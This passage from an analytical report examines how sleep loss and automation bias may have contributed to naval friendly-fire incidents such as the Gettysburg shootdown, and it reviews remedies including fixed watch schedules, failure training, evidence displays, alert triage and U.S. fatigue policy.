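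The two cases also have training in common. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who complained that unrealistic air battles in training teach crews to "just react". A crew with that habit could fire too quickly even when fully rested. Shukla does not list fatigue among the causes of the Tornado's loss.

Fatigue is much better established in the collisions of USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, which killed 17 sailors in 2017. Breaking Defense notes that investigators found the crews inadequately trained, severely overworked and regularly short of sleep. On John S. McCain, the bridge team also lost track of which console controlled the steering. Fatigue may have worsened that confusion, but confusion about a control system is different from deference to its advice. The collisions therefore support a link between fatigue and accidents but add little to the evidence on deference.

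### The limits of accident reports

Investigators already knew that the aircraft were friendly when they judged whether the Gettysburg crew had enough information. They measured the captain's decision against the "totality" of what was available to him. But people in a CIC never see all of that information in one place, and contradictory signals are much easier to recognise once the outcome is known. Investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second launch. By Shukla's timeline, the admiral would have had about 40 seconds to work out what had happened and intervene.

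The criticism that the IFF failures went unreported for hours does not depend on hindsight. The strike group's rules required a report, and someone could have seen at 22:00, before any jet was in danger, that failing to make one was wrong. This finding is therefore more secure than the judgement that the captain should have recognised the jets in the last minute.

The redactions make it difficult to weigh fatigue against the other causes. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the 152-page Gettysburg report, the most heavily redacted of the four. The full version may record each operator's sleep and hours awake, which would have given the investigators good grounds for mentioning fatigue, or it may only say in general terms that people were tired.

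Even a complete report might not settle how much fatigue mattered. The shootdown followed a failed IFF system, an unreliable data link, a change of watch, a limited briefing and a recent attack. A single event cannot show whether the crew would have held fire had they known about the IFF fault, however tired they were, or whether rest would have led them to ask one more question despite the fault.

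A larger problem is that there is no count of tired crews who checked their systems properly. Let a be the share of wrongful engagements in which the crew were tired, and b the share of all comparable watches on which crews were tired. Then

risk when tired ÷ risk when rested = [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]

Most sailors at sea are short of sleep, so finding a tired crew after an accident is weak evidence that fatigue caused it. Suppose crews were tired in 80 percent of wrongful engagements. If crews were tired on half of all watches, tired crews would have four times the risk of rested ones. If they were tired on 80 percent of watches, both groups would have the same risk, and at 90 percent, tired crews would have less than half the risk of rested ones.

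Near misses would help fill this gap, but there is no public count of them either. In December 2026, U.S. officials were investigating whether friendly fire had brought down an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz. One official said near-fratricides "have been common" there, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*. Some mistakes end harmlessly by luck. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American drone, but a radar malfunction kept the missiles from reaching it, according to Business Insider.

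The third aircraft that Gettysburg targeted is the closest to a comparison case. The crew, the hour and the faulty equipment were presumably much the same, yet nobody fired. The press accounts do not explain why. An operator may have held back after checking other information, which would make this an example of a tired crew verifying successfully. It is also possible that the radio call simply reached them in time, in which case the incident would be little evidence about verification.

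### Why the experiments and accidents can both be right

Experiments measure average behavior, while investigators study rare, serious failures, so a single shootdown among thousands of watches does not contradict the experimental results. Tired operators could check automated aids more on most nights, as the Berlin students did, and a tired crew could still fire at a friendly jet.

The conditions also differed in ways that probably matter more than fatigue alone. The Berlin students knew that their aid could be wrong and could test each diagnosis. The new watch on Gettysburg did not know that IFF was failing, and IFF was one of the sources they would normally use to test an identification. They also had a minute or two to decide, and missile attacks earlier that night gave them good reason to hurry.

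The naval sonar experiment matches the situation on Gettysburg no more closely. Its operators worked alone, and a false cue could at worst lower their score. On Gettysburg, failing to shoot at a real missile could have killed many of the crew. When waiting is also dangerous, fear of making an error does not clearly lead people to check more.

Among the experiments, Greer's team game may be the closest match to the Gettysburg case, although it included no decision aid. Tired players in the game shared less of the information that only they could see. On Gettysburg, operators who knew about the IFF resets did not pass the information on, and the CIC team could not correct the captain's picture. Fatigue could have kept the operators from speaking up, but so could poor training or reluctance to challenge a captain.

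A simulator experiment could separate some of these explanations. Rested and sleep-restricted crews would face the same returning aircraft with an intermittent IFF fault, and half of each group would learn about the fault beforehand. If missing information is the main problem, both rested and tired crews should often fail without the warning and do much better with it. If fatigue itself increases deference, tired crews should make more wrongful engagements even with the same information and time to check. In further trials, the outgoing crew could conduct the handover, which would show whether tired people are more likely to fail to mention the fault.

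## What the evidence supports in practice

The best-tested remedy for deference is training in which operators see the aid fail. In one experiment, 80 percent of people without that experience missed the first fault that the aid did not announce, compared with 18 percent of those who had it. But the training helped only against the kind of failure they had practised, and the experiment did not involve sleep loss. Measures that improve sailors' sleep have been tested on tired crews at sea, but the researchers recorded sleep and reaction time, not how the crews used an aid.

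### Fixed watch hours and protected sleep

Fixed watch hours let the body clock settle. The best evidence for them at sea is that the same destroyer crew members had steadier reaction times on a fixed 3/9 schedule (three hours on, nine off) than on a rotating 5/15 schedule (five on, fifteen off), although they slept no longer.

Fixed hours work only if the rest of the ship's day fits around them. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Navy's Use of Sleep-Optimized Watchbill Continues to Rise* describes how the cruiser USS San Jacinto did this on a seven-month deployment. Its captain, John Cordle, gave each watch section a set time to sleep, even in daylight. He ended the ship-wide calls for lights-out and waking, moved evening prayer to lunchtime, and held no meetings before 09:00 or after 16:00. Drills and operations could still interrupt this schedule.

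Cordle wrote in a 2017 post for the U.S. Naval Institute that the method cost almost nothing. That is probably true financially, but fitting all meetings into seven hours is a burden. He was also judging his own ship, where several things changed at once.

The longest break on 3/9 is only nine hours. The crew of USS Stockdale tried a variant with three hours on, three off, three on and 15 off. It keeps the same six hours of watch a day at fixed times but allows one long sleep. Like 3/9, it needs four watch sections.

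Shattuck, Matsangas and colleagues (2022), in *Crew Endurance Training Program for the US Navy*, report that the commander of the surface forces told ships to adopt 24-hour schedules by the end of 2017 but let each ship choose its own. The researchers then trained more than 1,160 sailors and marines, who rated the course highly, but these ratings don't measure whether anyone slept more. Surface sailors were still well short of sleep in the Navy's 2023 assessment.

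Protected sleep is time when nobody may call a sailor for routine work. The surface force requires 7.5 hours of it a day, according to LaGoy and colleagues, but only 24 percent of the officers they surveyed said they often used protected sleep to deal with fatigue. At most 13 percent said they often used any one of the other remedies. Even on a ship that meets the rule, sailors may not be rested. The review *Seafarer fatigue* notes that interruptions and broken sleep can limit recovery when the official rest hours are correct.

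A nap can make up some of the lost sleep, and the two-process model gives a rough estimate of how much. Without a nap, a sailor who usually sleeps five hours, wakes at 07:00 and has the watch from midnight to 03:00 has a sleep pressure of about 0.69 at the start of the watch and 0.74 at the end. Sleeping for 90 minutes from 15:00 lowers these values to about 0.57 and 0.63, so sleep pressure at the end of the watch is lower than it would have been at the start without the nap. The calculation ignores the body clock and assumes that the sailor falls asleep at once.

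In *Advancing Readiness by Tailoring Sleep Tactics*, Rogers, Rodden and colleagues list naps and "sleep banking" (sleeping extra before a demanding period) among the tactics that military sleep specialists favour. The list comes from discussions at a conference, not from trials. A nap takes little time, but someone has to keep the afternoon free for it.

### Showing commanders who is tired

Few tired officers ask to be relieved. In *A Survey Exploring How Watch Officers Manage Effects of Sleep Restrictions*, only 9 percent of merchant officers had ever asked to skip a watch because of severe fatigue, and 76.5 percent did not ask for a replacement when they felt sleepy on the bridge. LaGoy and colleagues surveyed naval officers and found that 93 percent thought crews underreport fatigue. The most common explanation, given by 71 percent, was that reporting is pointless when no solution is available.

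A forecast based on sleep data does not depend on anyone speaking up. In Markwald and colleagues' study of nine destroyers, captains received a summary of their crew's sleep every two weeks. They used it to confirm which departments were struggling, set quiet hours, adjust Wi-Fi in the sleeping quarters, move drills and meetings, and check whether a new watch schedule had improved sleep. A fortnightly average can inform decisions about a ship's routine, but not about who should be on watch on a given night.

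Some captains also wanted that information. One asked for names, to be able to replace the chief helmsman before a difficult manoeuvre if that sailor had slept badly. Forecasts are weakest for individual sailors, because fatigue models are based on group averages. Markwald and colleagues also want assurances that nobody will use the data to punish sailors.

Their planned replacement for the rings collects data automatically through hubs on the ship and reports in near real time. The U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *New OWL Tool Seeks to Improve Sleep Patterns, Boost Readiness* describes a related fatigue tool that was due to go to more than a dozen ships after a trial on USS Shoup. In 2023, GAO found that the Navy had not funded the expansion of two pilot programmes for monitoring fatigue. Markwald and colleagues have not yet compared the sleep data with operational results,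 so it is unknown whether forecasts prevent mistakes.

Leaders also have to change their plans in response to a warning. Cordle notes in *Toward a Navy Fatigue Management Program* that, before the carrier Truman's collision, a risk briefing had identified fatigue among senior leaders as a danger. He proposes "go/no-go" criteria, which would set in advance how tired a crew can be before the ship delays or stops an operation. These criteria would supply the thresholds that many of the officers in LaGoy's study lacked.

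### A second watchstander with a duty to challenge

A second person can catch an operator's mistake only if they don't make the same one. In a hypothetical example, two people each miss 20 percent of an aid's errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4 percent of the errors. If half of each person's misses happen because the display misleads everyone who looks at it, both miss about 11 percent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and three people on Gettysburg shared the same false picture of the situation.

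The second watchstander should therefore start from different information, such as the flight schedule or a call to the carrier, and identify the contact before hearing the aid's label. A formal duty to challenge might make it easier for a junior sailor to question a captain. The evidence for this is indirect. Fatigue may also weaken the safeguard when the crew most needs it, since the tired players in Greer's team game shared less of what they knew.

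Staffing one more station around the clock takes four more qualified people on a ship with four watch sections. A short-handed ship would have to use sailors who should be asleep. Giving the duty to someone already in the CIC, only for the few minutes when a missile launch is possible, would take much less crew time.

### Practising with aids that fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested failure training in 2008 with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students used AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system from the Berlin night-shift experiment. All were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During an hour of practice with ten faults, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and failed to announce two of the faults for the other half. The students wrote down every fault they noticed,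 and the experimenter told them how they had done.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute just before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
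| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The percentages for the first fault appear to represent 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11. Even in such small groups, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The warned-only group had almost caught up by the second fault, so they seem to have learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning.

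Practice with missed alarms did not help students spot a wrong diagnosis. Both groups opened only about 60 percent of the readings relevant to checking the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that practice with wrong diagnoses had the reverse effect in an earlier experiment. Students checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more while the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust a particular function rather than the whole machine.

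A naval exercise would therefore need to test each kind of failure separately: a contact the aid never flags, a wrong label, and a sensor that works only some of the time. Neither experiment covered the third kind, which is closest to what happened on Gettysburg. *Complacency and bias* states that training cannot prevent automation bias, which fits these results if "prevent" means "eliminate".

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because the students took the test right after their training. A crew might need reminders during a deployment, though too many could lead it to reject good advice. The training also requires simulator time, and writing realistic failures takes work.

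### Showing the evidence and the state of the sensors

People check less thoroughly when checking takes more steps. In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students opened 97.6 percent of the necessary readings when checking a diagnosis required two, and 93.1 percent when it required three or four. When they also had to adjust the system to see how it responded, they completed 91.1 percent of the check. On the most difficult checks, thoroughness fell most among students whose aid also carried out the repair. Putting the key evidence beside the recommendation should therefore increase checking, and could help tired operators most, since each step may feel harder to them.

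Easy access to the readings is not enough, however. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, while the students who caught the error had slowed down. A display could help by pointing out the contradiction itself, for example by showing "hostile, but climbing on an airliner's route" instead of "hostile" in one place and the contact's height in another.

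The prototype display from the TADMUS programme listed the evidence for and against its threat assessments in the 1990s, so the idea is practical. Showing this evidence takes screen space and design work. Operators may also trust the selected evidence and stop looking for anything else.

An operator also needs to know whether the sensors behind a recommendation are working. A label could show their recent history, such as "no friendly reply; IFF reset at 01:40". This would help a new watch section, like the one on Gettysburg, that had not heard about the fault.

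No experiment described here tested a display that warns crews of degraded sensors, but Kahn and colleagues conclude from airliner accidents that an interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. Equipment has difficulty detecting its own intermittent faults. One system could continually check identification friend or foe (IFF) replies against aircraft whose identity the crew already know. The main drawback would be false warnings, because a crew that sees "sensor degraded" all day will stop reading it.

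### How much to automate

The most automated aids help most with routine work. In the same experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students whose aid carried out the repair steps ordered the right repair in 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for those whose aids only gave a diagnosis or advice. When all the students then lost their aids, those who had used the simpler ones controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start. Those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than at the start, probably because they had gone two hours without practising.

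Sleep loss seems to make this trade-off worse, since the Berlin students with the most automated aid were much slower at night than by day after they lost the aid. A navy could automate most where a crew would have time to recover from a failure, and less where someone would have to take over within seconds.

Regular manual practice would help preserve the skill. A section could identify contacts by hand for part of a quiet watch and then compare its answers with the aid's. The work would be slower and less accurate during practice. Students without an aid diagnosed about 91 percent of faults correctly, compared with nearly 100 percent for those with a working aid.

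Skill alone does not protect against a bad recommendation. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid correctly diagnosed the fault that the aid got wrong, compared with 24 of the 42 with an aid. All had the same basic training, so the aided students who failed could probably have found the answer themselves. Even so, on these figures, an aid improves overall accuracy unless it is wrong more than about one time in five. That estimate is based on a single wrong diagnosis by the aid and treats all mistakes as equally serious.

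### Six alerts in one minute

All these measures depend on the operator having time to check. The tired students in Berlin took 22.7 seconds on average to check a diagnosis and order a repair. Suppose a check in a CIC takes equally long and six alerts arrive in one minute. Checking them all would take 6 × 22.7 seconds, or about 136 seconds, more than twice the time available.

| Arrangement | Checks per person | Time needed per person |
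|---|---|---|
| One person checks all six | 6 | 136 seconds |
| Two people share them | 3 | 68 seconds |
| Three people share them | 2 | 45 seconds |
| One person checks two, preset rules handle four | 2 | 45 seconds |

Being more careful or better rested would not help. Students took 19.6 seconds per check by day, and at that speed six checks would still take 118 seconds. If the alerts kept coming at the same rate, a tired operator working alone would have about 17 waiting after five minutes.

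The 23-second figure comes from a process-control simulation, and a real check could be much shorter or longer. A glance at a contact's height takes a few seconds, while a radio call to the carrier may take a minute. But even at ten seconds each, six checks would fill the whole minute.

The crew therefore has to decide beforehand which alerts to check, which to share and which to leave to the machine. Sorting alerts during an attack would use up the few seconds available for checking them, and sleep loss makes people's choices more erratic. One reasonable rule is to start with alerts where a mistake would kill people and independent evidence is quickly available. Under this rule, the crew would check a recommendation to fire at a contact on the carrier's approach path before checking a label on a distant fishing boat.

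A crew can estimate how many errors it will miss by relying on an automated aid. If the aid is right 95 percent of the time and four alerts a minute go unchecked, about one wrong answer will get through every five minutes. A captain may accept that error rate for labels that someone can correct later, but not for missile launches.

### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the operator's measured state. It might infer drowsiness from eye movements or recent sleep and take over some tasks, slow the flow of alerts or call a second person. In principle, this would help tired operators without making rested ones passive.

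There is little evidence that it works for tired operators. TRACLabs' public description of its robot project includes no findings, and the eye-tracking model tested by Ficarella and colleagues did little better than guessing.

False alarms would be a problem even with a much better detector. Suppose it catches 80 percent of the moments when an operator is impaired and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. If operators are impaired 5 percent of the time, only about 30 percent of its alarms will be correct. If they are impaired 40 percent of the time, 84 percent will be correct, but the alarm will be on for 38 percent of the watch, which is more often than a ship could replace its operators.

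It is also unclear what the system should do when it detects a problem. Taking over more work could make a drowsy operator drowsier and less ready to step in, while handing work back gives it to the person least able to do it. Tesla chose something like the second approach after crashes in which drivers had stopped paying attention. According to Kahn and colleagues, a December 2023 software update added more prominent warnings and could eventually suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond. The update's effect was still unclear in 2024, and U.S. regulators had opened a new investigation.

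Any automatic change to the division of work also creates doubt about who is doing what, much like the steering confusion on USS John S. McCain. It would be safer to start by using the detector's alarm only to call another person.

### U.S. policy in 2026

American military policy has focused on sleep. According to the Uniformed Services University, 138 researchers, officers and officials met in Bethesda, Maryland, on 3 and 4 June 2026 for a summit on sleep and fatigue. Cordle calls it the first of its kind. Research presented there found that nearly 85 percent of deployed service members sleep less than the recommended seven hours, according to *At Sleep and Fatigue Management Summit, Military Experts Call Healthy Sleep a Readiness Issue* (Benedek, 2026).

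The summit was partly a response to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2024), which found that nobody had clear responsibility for managing fatigue across the armed forces. GAO also counted nearly 130 fatigue research projects between 2017 and 2023. Forty-eight used wearable devices, often the same type or even the same model. Seven of GAO's nine recommendations are now complete. The two still open call for a full list of this research and for using the list to avoid duplication.

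One of the completed recommendations was that the Navy name someone to lead its work on fatigue. It chose the Office of Warfighting Advantage, a choice reported to GAO in December 2025. The office describes its job as improving performance, solving problems and spreading lessons across the Navy, without specifically mentioning fatigue. That role could suit the task, but the office will have to balance fatigue against its other work.

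Cordle, who worked on fatigue policy as a Navy engineer after leaving command, welcomes the appointment. He says the main obstacle was that nobody would take responsibility for the problem, and that many of the specialists who helped him draft a Navy-wide policy have left and not been replaced. He had already asked for such a policy by the end of 2019, in *Make Crew Endurance an Operational Warfighting Imperative*. The draft was still unsigned when he published it in mid-2026.

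The draft calls for 24-hour watch schedules, eight hours of protected sleep, wearable sensors and a sleep expert in every unit, but it does not mention decision aids. A crew could follow it completely without ever practising with an aid that fails or deciding which alerts to check during an attack.

### What combat and crew shortages allow

Critics of fatigue rules can reasonably object that an enemy will not time attacks to suit a crew's sleep schedule. Benedek reports that Terry Rauch, a senior Pentagon health official, told the summit that constant drone surveillance in Ukraine had largely ended normal rest cycles and safe rear areas. A ship within range of missiles and drones may face the same problem. Cordle's draft allows for this to the extent that it leaves commanders free to carry out any mission.

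Crew shortages limit what can be done about fatigue, even in peacetime. Military Times' *Watchdog: surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep* (2023) reports that fatigue has been especially hard to reduce in the engineering and combat systems departments because they lack qualified sailors. Combat systems sailors maintain and operate many of the sensors and weapons that decision aids depend on. On USS Jason Dunham, sailors on the 6/6 schedule worked 105 hours a week, or 15 hours a day. Eight hours of sleep would have left them one hour a day to eat, wash and do everything else. The ship needed more people or less work, because rearranging those hours could not have made the schedule restful.

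The objection is weaker for the days before and after a fight, when a captain can clear the ship's routine, as one of the destroyer captains did. Sailors can also nap or sleep longer before an expected attack.

During an attack, a tired crew has to rely on preparations it has already made. The measures best suited to combat are sensor warnings, quick access to evidence, practice with failures and agreed rules for what to check, because none of them requires anyone to sleep more that night. Researchers have not yet shown how well these measures work for people in the sixth week of short sleep.
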